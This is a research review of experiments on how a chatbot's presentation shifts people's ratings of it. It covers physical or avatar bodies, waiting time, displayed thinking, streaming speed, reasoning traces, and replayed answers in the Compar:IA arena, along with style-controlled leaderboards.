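In *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (2011), participants moved books with the help of a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on live video. They cooperated readily in both cases, but were more likely to carry out an unusual request when the robot was in the room. The request was to throw books in the trash, according to Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019) in *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*. People may find it awkward to refuse a robot in the same room, so their obedience doesn't show that they think it gives good answers.

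Deng and colleagues reviewed 65 studies published between 2003 and 2017, before today's chatbots. On people's perceptions of the system, 43 results favored a physical body, 7 went against it and 7 were neutral. On task performance, 37 favored a body, 3 went against it and 12 were neutral. These counts don't reflect how large each effect was or how many people took part, and publication bias could exaggerate the benefit of a body.

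### The same words from different bodies

In *Talking body* (2024), Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues separated the effect of an assistant's body from that of its voice. They made three-minute videos in which a woman planned a vacation with a travel assistant called Otto. Otto was either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot and had one of four voices, ranging from basic text-to-speech to a human recording. The script was the same in every video. The researchers recruited 800 people online and analyzed the answers of 785, about 100 for each version.

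The main results exclude one voice, a human recording distorted to sound robotic, because it drew complaints. In the remaining data, the body had no detectable effect on either of two trust scales (p = 0.852 and p = 0.221), on perceived intelligence (p = 0.692) or on likeability (p = 0.548). The differences in trust work out to about 0.02 and 0.10 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.16, so a large effect is unlikely in this setting.

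The voice affected more of the ratings than the body did, but neither significantly changed trust or perceived intelligence. People rated the speaker 0.10 points more humanlike than the robot on a 5-point scale. Only lights in the robot's eyes and mouth showed that it was talking, so this may be a poor test of a humanlike body. The groups may also have differed somewhat, because the researchers collected the data for one version at a time.

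Abdi, Tojib and colleagues (2022) used a more lifelike body in *A study on the influence of service robots’ level of anthropomorphism*. Participants imagined they were tourists and got sightseeing advice from a hotel concierge in a simulated lobby. The concierge was an android with a human face, the simpler Pepper robot, or a tablet. All three were computer animations. Participants then rated, on a 7-point scale, how likely they were to follow the advice. The last column of the table is calculated from the reported test statistics.

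| Android compared with | People | Score of the alternative | Score of the android | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper, first experiment | 62 | 5.19 | 5.97 | 0.63 |
| Tablet | 168 | 5.48 | 5.95 | 0.42 |
| Pepper, later experiment | 122 | 5.53 | 5.64 | 0.08 |

The comparison with the tablet best isolates the effect of the body, because the android and the tablet gave the same recommendations and, when they spoke, used the same voice. A difference of 0.42 means that, about 62% of the time, a random person who saw the android would be more willing to follow its advice than one who saw the tablet. Pepper had a more robotic voice than the android, so those comparisons changed the voice as well as the body. The later of these comparisons had about twice as many people as the first and found almost no difference (p = 0.65).

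People found the android much more humanlike than the tablet (5.57 against 3.04), but they found Otto's robot body less humanlike than a speaker. Perhaps a body helps only if it makes the system seem human. In the later experiment, however, people were no more willing to follow the android's advice than Pepper's, even though they found the android much more humanlike and more persuasive.

### One language model in several forms

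Researchers can now put the same language model behind a text box, a voice or a face. This makes the systems similar in ability, but their answers are no longer identical because the model writes new replies in each conversation.

In *Future You* (2025), people talked to an AI-generated version of their future selves by text, by voice or through an avatar. The three forms did not differ significantly in engagement, trust or persuasion. Realism scores were 5.71 for text, 5.55 for voice and 5.41 for the avatar, and only text and voice scored significantly higher than the control condition (4.60). Each group had only about 23 people, so the experiment could reliably detect only large differences.

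*Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (2025) compares a robot with a chatbot, each with and without an empathetic tone. The robot scored about one point higher for perceived empathy. It averaged 25.3 with the empathetic tone and 25.7 without it, while the chatbot averaged 24.1 and 24.8. The empathetic version scored lower in both cases. The researchers concluded that neither the robot body nor the tone was particularly effective at making participants feel empathy.

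Krajcovic, Demcak and Kuric (2026), in *Talking surveys*, collected 2,265 responses from 80 people in the UK, who answered follow-up questions from either a photorealistic talking agent or a text chatbot. People gave the talking agent more detailed and informative answers but were not significantly more satisfied with it. Some disliked the delays between turns or found the agent uncanny. The study did not test the face and voice separately. Participants also spoke to the agent instead of typing, which could by itself explain the fuller answers. The study assessed what people told the AI, not what they thought of its answers.

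Two small studies found higher ratings for a voice without a body. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), ten people with psychology training played a stressed first-year student. Each talked to two support systems, both by voice alone and with a virtual human on screen.

| Rating from 0 to 10 | Voice alone | Virtual human |
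|---|---|---|
| Trust | 7.5 | 7.05 |
| Quality of the conversation | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| How well it addressed their concerns | 8.15 | 7.2 |

The researchers report these averages without a significance test, and ten people are too few to establish differences of this size. For one system, the voice-only version was ChatGPT's own voice mode, while the other version used a virtual human from a different company, Soul Machines, so the voices may also have differed in quality. In interviews, one participant liked having a friendly face to talk to, another was distressed by the face's negative expressions, and a third said that a voice alone let them imagine someone they trusted.

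The second study is *Botson* (Abu-raddaha, Bellaire and colleagues, 2026), named after a small 3D-printed robot. Six people worked on a crossword with help from Botson and from a voice-only version of ChatGPT, both running GPT-4o. They rated the voice-only system 4.33 out of 5 for helpfulness and the robot 2.83, though half found the robot more fun. When asked which they trusted more to give correct or useful answers, their average was neutral (3.00), although an even split of strong opinions could produce the same average.

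Botson had a deliberately robotic voice, and users had to press a button to start talking, while ChatGPT sounded natural and let them speak freely. Participants said the conversation with ChatGPT flowed better. Botson's instructions also limited its replies to about 30 words. These differences, rather than its body, may explain Botson's lower helpfulness score.

### Why a body helps in some studies and not in others

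One reason is that bodies differ in how much social presence they create. A robot in the room probably creates more than a face on a screen, which would fit Li's findings. But the form of the body may also change which behaviors matter. *The virtual and the physical* (Mutlu, 2020) describes two experiments in which a virtual character and a robot looked away from the user at natural moments in a conversation. This made the robot, but not the virtual character, seem more thoughtful. It also led people to tell the virtual character, but not the robot, more about themselves.

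Mutlu suggests that people treat a character on a screen as part of a scripted play, but try to work out what a robot is and what it wants. This explanation is speculative, and Mutlu acknowledges that sampling or measurement errors could have caused the difference. The experiments were also separate, and an effect that is significant in only one may still be the same size in both.

Appearance also creates expectations. For example, Deng and colleagues write that people expect a humanoid robot with a moving mouth to be better at conversation than a catlike robot with a molded one. A system with a realistic face may therefore disappoint people more than a text box would if it replies slowly or misses the point. Deng and colleagues also suggest that people may blame themselves for accepting a bad suggestion from a subordinate robot, but may see the same failure in a superior robot as incompetence.

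In 1970, the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed the uncanny valley, the idea that people like machines more as they become more humanlike, until a machine that is almost human suddenly seems eerie. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of the uncanny valley and trust. Many reported that eeriness reduces trust, but others found no significant effect. Most of the 53 studies used still images or hypothetical scenarios.

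A proper test for an uncanny valley needs at least three levels of human-likeness, or five by a stricter standard, and separate ratings of how humanlike and how eerie each level is. Comparing a single avatar with plain text cannot reveal a valley, because a low score could also come from a poor voice or slow replies. People were more willing to follow the hotel android's advice than the tablet's, even though the android's human face and slightly robotic movements might be expected to seem eerie.

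Novelty could raise ratings at first. People may enjoy a talking robot the first time they use one, as half of Botson's users did, and care less about it later. Deng and colleagues argue that first impressions based on appearance matter less once people have seen what a robot can do. Paid annotators might therefore show a smaller effect than people in a single experimental session.

People may also say they trust a humanlike system more without relying on it more. Alipour and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which people tended to report more trust in an agent that looked more human, but how much they trusted its advice during the task depended mainly on how good the advice was.

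### The missing preference data

None of the experiments above collected preference data to train a model. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes such data as preferences between two pieces of text and lists the influence of the user interface as an open question. No published preference dataset appears to isolate the effect of a face or body on judgments of the same answer.

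Some researchers collect preferences about systems with bodies. In *Body of Her*, Ao (2024) trained a virtual human with RLHF on about 20,000 pairwise comparisons of video clips with sound. Annotators considered how it spoke, listened and handled objects, whether its identity stayed consistent, and whether its answers were safe. For *REALM* (2026), 25 people compared side-by-side videos of the humanoid robot Ameca reacting to a speaker under different control methods. In both studies, the two options had the same kind of body, so a general liking for bodies would not affect which one people chose. A reward model trained on such data could learn which expressions and gestures raters prefer, but not how much having a face affects their preferences.

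*InterSocialBench* (2026) asks people what, in various situations at home, a companion robot should do, such as offer comfort or stay quietly nearby. Participants judged rendered scenarios, and the researchers treat what happens with a physical robot as a separate question. People might well choose differently with a real robot beside them.

*The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the effect of presence in training data. The researchers showed 31 people the same 25 pairs of robot routes in virtual reality, in a video from above and in a first-person video, and collected 2,325 choices. People's preferences were more consistent in some formats than in others, and robots trained on preferences from different formats behaved differently.

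However, the robot's body was the same in every format, and people judged how it drove around obstacles and a person, not what it said. They also reported a clearer sense of space in virtual reality than in the first-person video. Some of their choices may have changed because they could see the routes better, which would make the format a source of information as well as a possible bias.

There is also some evidence that giving language models a face could change which one people prefer. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026), 59 people practiced clinical conversations with two language models behind an avatar: HAL, a custom model meant to be humanlike, and GPT-4o-mini. Only 22% found HAL more natural and humanlike, while 54% chose GPT-4o-mini. The researchers concluded that HAL's human-likeness did not carry over to embodied conversation.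 The avatar may not be the cause, since live spoken conversation differs from text in other ways too, but developers shouldn't assume that text preferences will hold for an avatar.

Hamada and Gu have built a tool that adds an avatar to an existing voice AI without changing the AI's voice or how it generates replies. Researchers can use it to compare having no avatar, a still one, or one whose mouth moves with the speech. Hamada and Gu have not yet measured its effect on users. They point out that in a live conversation a face may change what the user says, and therefore what the AI replies, so the comparison would measure these changes together.

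To isolate the effect of the body, they suggest giving everyone the same recorded audio. For preference data, researchers could play two recorded answers in the same voice and show a face with only one of them, chosen at random. They could then estimate β for the face from the votes. To test whether a face also changes which content people prefer, researchers could show the face with both answers and compare the winners with those from audio alone.

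## Laboratory experiments on waiting time and displayed reasoning

When a chatbot "thinks" before it answers, the user may encounter a delay, a display suggesting that work is under way, and reasoning that can help them check the answer. The user cannot judge whether the answer is right from a delay or a display of work, so any effect they have on its rating is a presentation effect. Reasoning differs because a rater who spots a mistake in it learns something about the answer. Many products and some experiments combine all three.

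### Waiting for the first word

Tan and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of delay. They had 240 US adults use GPT-4o on a custom chat page that delayed the first word of every reply by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Participants saw only a pulsing cursor while they waited, and the text then appeared at the same speed for everyone. Some did creation tasks, such as writing a slogan, and others did advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend considering a career change. After three tasks, participants rated the replies as a whole on 7-point scales.

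Thoughtfulness ratings averaged 5.76 after a 2-second delay, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Usefulness ratings were higher after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 against 6.19). The 20-second group's usefulness ratings did not differ significantly from either. These gaps are about 0.3 standard deviations, and delay accounted for only 3 to 4% of the variation in each rating (partial η² = 0.037 for thoughtfulness and 0.032 for usefulness).

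Delay had no significant effect on the other five ratings, which included clarity and trust. A strict correction for testing seven ratings would require a p-value below about 0.007. The effect on thoughtfulness (p = 0.007) is at that threshold, and the effect on usefulness (p = 0.028) is above it.

Waiting 20 seconds instead of 2 also had no detectable effect on how many prompts people sent or how much text they copied. The type of task mattered more, with people sending an average of 6.2 prompts for creation tasks and 5.1 for advice tasks.

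Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 45% said it made little or no difference. Another 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and 14% suspected a technical problem. This suspicion was most common after the longest wait, 20 seconds, which may be why that wait did not raise usefulness further.

### Why identical answers matter

The answers participants saw were not the same, because participants wrote their own prompts and GPT-4o composed each reply on the spot. However, WSN (2026), a student newspaper, reported that people preferred slower responses "despite identical output across conditions", and NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* quotes Tan as saying that a pause can make "the same response" feel more thoughtful.

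Random assignment still supports the conclusion that delay raised the ratings, but the delay may have done so partly by changing the conversations. Twelve people said they had adapted to the wait, for example by putting more information into a single prompt, and a fuller prompt may well get a better reply. The researchers counted prompts but did not compare their wording, so they can't rule this out. Their experiment is good evidence that delay can improve people's opinion of a chatbot they are using, but weaker evidence that a wait makes the same text seem better.

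The researchers also excluded 63 of the 309 people because their typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended. That margin is 0.4 seconds for a 2-second wait and 4 seconds for a 20-second one, so most of the people excluded were probably in the 2-second group. If the exclusions removed people with slow connections or long conversations from that group alone, the groups were no longer fully comparable.

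Tan and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues that avoids the problem of varying content by keeping the images identical. Users of image generators often took longer waits as a sign that the AI was "thinking harder", and sometimes rated the images higher after longer waits.

Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Gnewuch and colleagues (2022) in which a delay had opposite effects on a chatbot's social presence and on people's intention to use it. Novices also reacted differently from experienced users, so the effect of delay on preference data may depend on who the raters are.

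### A chatbot that shows its thinking

Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a recent situation that had caused difficult feelings. Before each reply, two of the three groups saw an animation and a sentence or two of "thinking" for five seconds. One of these groups read promises of empathy and a "safe and supportive environment", and the other read promises of expert guidance and evidence-based strategies. The third group saw no thinking. GPT-4o wrote the replies from the same instructions in all three groups, so although the wording varied, it should not have differed systematically between groups.

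| Rating | No thinking | Emotional thinking | Expert thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 35.2 | 49.1 | 39.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 61.7 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.01 | 4.71 | 4.22 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.19 | 5.29 | 5.58 |
| Wish to use it again (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.36 | 4.24 |

Compared with no thinking, emotional thinking significantly raised emotional responsiveness and warmth, and expert thinking raised understanding and trust. The differences in competence and in the wish to use the chatbot again were not significant.

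Many participants took the display as evidence of effort. One in the expert group felt the chatbot "was working for me to solve my problem", while one who saw no thinking complained of "minimal effort". But the display could also raise expectations that the reply did not meet. A participant in the expert group expected a strategic, personalized response and was disappointed by basic advice. Others found the emotional thinking patronizing or fake, especially when they had asked about a practical matter such as a habit. These reactions resemble the results of the labor illusion experiments, in which displayed work lowered ratings of a visibly poor result.

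The group without thinking did not wait the extra five seconds, so its lower ratings could reflect the missing delay, the missing text or both. The two thinking groups waited equally long, so waiting time does not confound the comparison between them. Emotional thinking scored about 10 points higher than expert thinking on emotional responsiveness (p = 0.047), so the wording of the display mattered as well as its presence. However, the scale measured whether the chatbot expressed emotions and sympathized with the user, and the emotional thinking did both explicitly. Some of the increase may therefore reflect an accurate description of what people had read rather than a changed opinion of the advice.

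A better control group would wait five seconds and see only a cursor. Comparing it with a group that gets instant replies would measure the effect of delay, and comparing it with a group that sees the thinking during the same wait would measure the effect of the display. Researchers would also need to ask separate questions about the advice and the chatbot, and give the same advice to people with the same problem.

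The displayed thinking in this experiment stated the chatbot's aims but contained no reasoning about the problem, so it couldn't help anyone check the advice. The experiment shows that such a display can affect people without giving them useful information. Cox and colleagues cite a related study in which Schmidmaier and colleagues replaced a mental health chatbot's typing indicator with short remarks such as "That makes me sad" and found that this increased perceived empathy.

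### How the text appears on screen

Most chatbots show an answer while the model is writing it, so users can watch the work being done. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman, 2025) tested how the speed at which text appears affects judgments. Its 297 participants imagined writing pieces such as a story or a business email, and clicked a button to have AI continue the text. The researchers had prepared every continuation in advance and chose at random how it would appear. Participants rated each continuation from −2 to 2 after it had appeared in full.

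| Display | Words per minute | Quality of text | Reading comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 160 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Medium | 600 | 0.96 | 1.09 |
| Fast | 6,000 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Backwards | 600 | 0.67 | −0.10 |
| Letters in random order | 600 | 0.61 | −0.31 |

The researchers had predicted no difference in quality, since the texts were the same, but they found a small one (partial η² = 0.02, p < 0.001). Much of it came from the backwards and random displays, which ordinary chatbots don't use. The gap between medium and fast was 0.14 points, or about 0.17 standard deviations, which was statistically significant but about half the size of the effects that Tan and colleagues found for delay.

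People still described the texts as if the writing itself differed. One said the faster versions "often lacked depth", and another found "a lot more creativity" in the text whose letters appeared in random order.

The results fit ease of reading better than the effort heuristic. If people gave credit for apparent effort, slow text should have scored highest for quality. Instead, medium-speed text scored highest for both quality and comfort, and the quality ratings of slow and fast text did not differ significantly. However, a 100-word passage takes about 38 seconds to appear at the slow speed, 10 at the medium speed and one at the fast speed, so annoyance at the wait could have cancelled out any credit for effort. One participant did say that slow text gave "an illusion that the computer is using more power".

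*"Word-by-Word" or "Line-by-Line" presentation?* (Jin and Gong, 2026) compared two ways of revealing an answer. According to Chen and colleagues, people accepted answers more readily when they appeared word by word, because they felt more immersed. The advantage was smaller when people needed to understand the content. Annotators who have to check an answer might therefore be less susceptible to this effect than casual users, although accepting an answer is not the same as preferring it to another.

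Chen and colleagues, who studied streamed and instant answers in real votes, propose an experiment to test whether people prefer gradual text because it suggests effort or because it is easier to read. All participants would see the same answer over the same length of time, either unfolding at a readable pace or appearing mostly in a final burst. The researchers would tell half of them that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model does. If the advantage of gradual text shrinks in that half while they find it just as comfortable to read, the other participants were probably inferring effort from the pace. If it doesn't shrink, ease of reading is the better explanation.

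### Reasoning shown with right and wrong answers

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether displayed reasoning helps people check an answer or only makes it look better. People should accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones if the reasoning helps them check, but more of both if it only makes answers look better. In the experiment, 125 high school graduates each saw eight hard mathematics, physics or chemistry problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for judging an answer correctly.

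Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument written afterwards in favor of the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
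| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument in favor | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, showing a reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so people became better at telling them apart. This doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that traces make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. The results for showing an argument in favor of the answer fit that conclusion better, since acceptance of both right and wrong answers rose. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so the argument's 4-point increase for wrong answers could easily be chance. Even the 15-point gain from the trace is uncertain, because each person contributed several judgments.

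*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) draws on earlier research to argue that explanations help only when people can verify the answer, and that people try to verify it only when doing so takes little effort. Yet participants in Palod's experiment who said they couldn't solve a problem still judged the answer correctly more often with a trace (58.9%) than without one (46.7%). They may have followed a solution they couldn't have found themselves, or noticed when the reasoning looked confused. These subgroups were small, so this is only weak evidence.

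Readers often fail to notice faulty reasoning. In the moral judgment experiment by Park and colleagues, people who missed a planted error trusted the AI almost as much as people who saw a flawless explanation. Participants were especially likely to overlook missing steps, perhaps because they filled in the gaps themselves. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources and visible inconsistencies made people rely less on incorrect answers, possibly because these features are easier to check.

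*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) varied the amount of reasoning that people saw before making a decision:

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI | Agreed when they knew something the AI didn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% |

People agreed with the AI more when they saw its reasoning, even after learning that it lacked a relevant fact. Extensive reasoning had no more effect than brief reasoning. This could mean that people responded more to the presence of reasoning than to its details, though the brief version may already have contained everything they found convincing.

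Researchers could test how displayed reasoning affects raters by showing the same answer with sound reasoning, with reasoning that looks similar but doesn't support it, or with none. In a similar experiment by Sharma and colleagues (2024), people who saw answers one at a time trusted those with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones. Raters might notice the difference if they saw both explanations side by side.

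The reasoning that people find most helpful may not help them most. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the arguments in favor, 72% of the arguments for and against, and 57% of the reasoning traces. But a different model wrote the arguments in favor after DeepSeek R1 had answered, and they did not show how R1 had worked. Training a model on these ratings would reward the format with which participants accepted the most wrong answers.

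## Votes in public chatbot arenas

An arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The votes are used to rank the models, and some developers also train on them. Most laboratory experiments give people set tasks, but arena visitors ask whatever they like, so researchers can use arenas to check whether presentation effects occur in real preference data. The two answers normally differ in both content and delivery, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of delivery. On one French site, a cost-saving feature happened to separate delivery from content. Elsewhere, researchers have adjusted the votes statistically, which gives much weaker evidence.

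### Stored answers on Compar:IA

Compar:IA, the French government's arena, lets visitors ask follow-up questions before they pick a winner or declare a tie. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that visitors had cast more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. They also surveyed people who had requested the data, and about a third of the 25 who replied used it to train models. The site's designers expected that people might see faster answers as more fluent or reliable, and that slower answers might lose votes regardless of their content.

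In March 2026 the site began storing answers to save money. When a visitor opened with a prompt that someone had recently given the same model, the site chose at random whether to replay a stored answer or have the model write a new one, which streamed onto the screen as the model wrote it.

The developers meant replays to look like streaming, so their code released the stored text in about fifteen pieces with short pauses. But the server cut each pause short whenever the other model produced text, so the median replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a fresh answer. Visitors saw the replayed answer appear almost at once, usually while the other model was still writing.

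For a given model and prompt, a random draw decided whether a visitor got a replay, so neither the visitor nor the quality of the answer could influence it. A reliable difference in votes must therefore come from the delivery. Comparing fast and slow answers without the random draw would reveal little about delivery, because long answers take longer to write, hard questions draw long answers, and reasoning models tend to be both slow and strong.

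Chen and colleagues checked that the draw had worked this way and found that 93% of replays matched an earlier answer word for word. The rest probably came from conversations missing from the public data. For the same model and prompt, replays were only about 1% longer than fresh answers, and visitors who got replays had similar histories on the site to those who got fresh answers. The draw was fair only for a given model and prompt, because some prompts and models had more replays than others. The share of replays also rose from 42% to 74% in early April. The main analysis therefore compares answers to the same prompt and adjusts for the week and the pair of models.

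It covers 1,005 decisive votes, meaning votes that picked a winner. A replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points. The pattern is easiest to see in the 363 votes where the site could have replayed either answer:

| Delivery of the two answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Both fresh | The left answer won 50% |
| Both replays | The left answer won 49% |
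| One fresh, one replay | The replay won 26% |

As the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, the cue made no difference when both answers shared it.

Leaving out ties makes the effect look larger. When the site could have replayed at least one of the answers, 36% of votes were ties, and replaying only one answer made a tie about 10 points less likely. If a tie counts as half a win, a replay lowered an answer's score by 15.9 points. Visitors therefore seem to have noticed a difference between answers they might otherwise have called equal, and they usually preferred the one that was not replayed.

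### The same text with two deliveries

The site had already streamed every replayed answer to another visitor. Chen and colleagues found 265 stored texts that had received decisive votes in both forms. On average, a text won 57% of these votes when the site streamed it and 29% when the site replayed it.

This comparison holds the words fixed, but the draw did not decide a text's first appearance, which had to be fresh. Replays therefore came later, typically within an hour or so. For the 44 texts where the draw decided every appearance, the gap was about the same (28 points) but much less certain.

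Visitors could also attach labels to their votes. They were 23 points less likely to call a replay complete than the same text when it streamed, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. The speed at which text appears doesn't change its accuracy, so this looks like the halo effect. The labels were also optional, and some voters may have chosen a criticism to justify a decision they had already made. In either case, the labels would mislead a developer who used them to measure accuracy.

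Thumbs-up ratings help show how much of the penalty came from the contrast with a streaming answer. When both answers were fresh, each got a thumbs-up 5.6% of the time. The rate for a replay was 3.0 percentage points lower when the other answer was fresh, and 1.4 points lower when the other answer was also a replay. About half of the penalty therefore remained without a streaming answer alongside, which suggests that replays would also get lower pointwise ratings.

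If a reward model receives only text, its training data would show the same words winning in one record and losing in another. Because the draw did not depend on the wording, replays should mostly add noise rather than teach the model to favor a particular style. The public data mark the replays, so developers can leave them out.

### From vote shares to Elo points

The Bradley–Terry formula converts a share of votes p into a score difference of ln(p / (1 − p)). This difference is ln(0.57 / 0.43) = 0.28 for the streamed text and ln(0.29 / 0.71) = −0.90 for the replay. The change in delivery therefore shifted the score difference by about 1.2 units, which is our estimate of β for this cue. Between two equally good answers, the streamed one would win about 76% of the time. By comparison, the human-author label in Haverals and Martin's experiment had a β of about 0.28.

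Leaderboards usually report scores on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Zilinskas and colleagues convert Bradley–Terry units to Elo points by multiplying by 400 / ln(10), or about 174, which makes the 1.2 units roughly 200 points.

The 200-point loss applies to a single replayed answer, compared with the same answer streaming against similar opponents. A model would lose that much on the leaderboard only if the site replayed all of its answers and streamed all of its rivals'. During the study, about 7% of opening answers were replays. At that rate, a model would lose less than 2 percentage points of its decisive votes, or about 12 Elo points, and most of this would cancel out because its rivals' answers included replays too.

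The conversion also treats β as constant, although the penalty may depend on the length of the answers. The estimated penalty was 19 points when the two answers averaged under 300 characters and 48 points when they averaged over 1,500. These estimates are imprecise, and a direct test showed no significant trend with length.

### Limits of the replay evidence

The site could replay an answer only if several people had typed the same prompt. Ten prompts made up 62% of the eligible answers, and one made up 19%. Many were short questions, such as what the capital of France is, and the site is popular in schools. On such questions, two good models may give almost the same answer, so delivery can have more influence on the vote. The penalty was still 24.3 points after Chen and colleagues removed the prompt with the most votes, so it does not depend on a single question. But people who ask long,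 unusual questions and read the answers closely may react differently.

The experiment does not show why replays lost. Visitors may have assumed that less effort went into the replays, found them harder to follow and skimmed them, or taken them for stock replies. The word "superficial" fits all three explanations, since people might use it for an answer that seemed low-effort or one they had skimmed.

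The effect is much larger than in the laboratory experiment by Zhou and colleagues, where text that appeared very fast scored about 0.17 standard deviations lower than text at a comfortable speed. With a difference of that size, the slower text would win about 55% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers. Arena visitors saw both kinds of delivery side by side, which may have made the contrast harder to ignore. The fast text in the arena also appeared faster than in the experiment, and the arena analysis counts only votes that picked a winner.

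A simpler explanation for the replay penalty would be that people favor whichever answer finishes last. Broukhim and colleagues found a small advantage of this kind for the second of two answers. If this preference caused the penalty, answers that stream slowly should also beat faster ones.

### Slow answers that stream

Chen and colleagues tested this with 80,205 decisive votes between two streamed answers. They measured whether each answer took longer than usual for its model, length and amount of reasoning. Some kinds of content may still take longer to write, so they also used server congestion. When a provider's servers were busy, its models answered everyone more slowly, so the delays other visitors had that day predict how long an answer will take but should have little to do with its quality.

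Slower answers did not win more often. With the congestion method, doubling the time an answer took changed its chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points. This range rules out a large advantage for slower answers, but not a moderate disadvantage. It also makes it unlikely that replays lost only because they finished first.

Tan and colleagues found in the laboratory that a pause before the first word made chatbot replies seem more thoughtful. The results are compatible because the two studies measured different waits. Tan's participants waited up to 20 seconds for the text to start, after which it appeared at a normal speed, whereas congestion could slow an answer all the way to its last word. Compar:IA also shows neither answer until both models have begun to respond. If one model is slow to start, both answers appear late, and visitors can't easily tell which model caused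 the delay. Any advantage from seeming more thoughtful would then mostly cancel out in the vote.

Doubling the wait did lower the chance of a follow-up question, by about 1.3 percentage points from an average of 23%. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. In 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a public collection of everyday conversations, slower replies also made people less likely to send another message. Some of these people may have had what they needed, so stopping isn't always a sign of dissatisfaction. But when both models are slow, a vote between them can't show how much the wait bothered visitors.

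### Adjusting votes for style

Arenas rarely vary presentation at random, so they try to remove its influence with style control. This method estimates how strongly length and formatting go with winning, then ranks models as if their answers had been alike in these respects. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it to Chatbot Arena, the best-known arena, which later became LMArena and is now called Arena. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model with four cue terms:

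P(A wins) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four z terms compare the answers' length and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each γ is the weight of one feature, like β in the earlier formula. For length,

z₁ = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

rescaled so that the weights are comparable. The division makes the difference relative. Between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), the ratio is only 0.02. Between 20 and 40 tokens it is 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. The computer fits the strengths and weights together, and the adjusted leaderboard uses only the strengths.

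Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, while lists, headers and bold text each had about 0.03 or less. If two models are equally strong, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation on this measure would win 56% of the time. A feature's weight depends on which other features are in the formula. When LMSYS left out length, the weight of lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists.

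Compar:IA now applies style control by default. The table compares the rank changes in the original analysis with those on the French site, which Zilinskas and colleagues recorded in July 2026.

| Arena | Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
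| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| Compar:IA, 2026 | GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Compar:IA, 2026 | Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Compar:IA, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |

The 2024 adjustment helped explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, had ranked so high. GPT-5.3's rise to first place may also look more plausible than its original rank, but that impression depends on what people already believe about the models. For outside evidence, Zilinskas and colleagues compared rankings from their own data with seven tests of ability in areas such as science, mathematics and coding. Style control slightly reduced agreement with all seven tests, though it might be expected to improve agreement if it removed only bias. The correlation with the broadest test, the Epoch Capabilities Index, fell from 0.717 to 0.703. None of the differences was statistically clear, and that index did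 not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium 2508, so it can't show whether their large moves were corrections.

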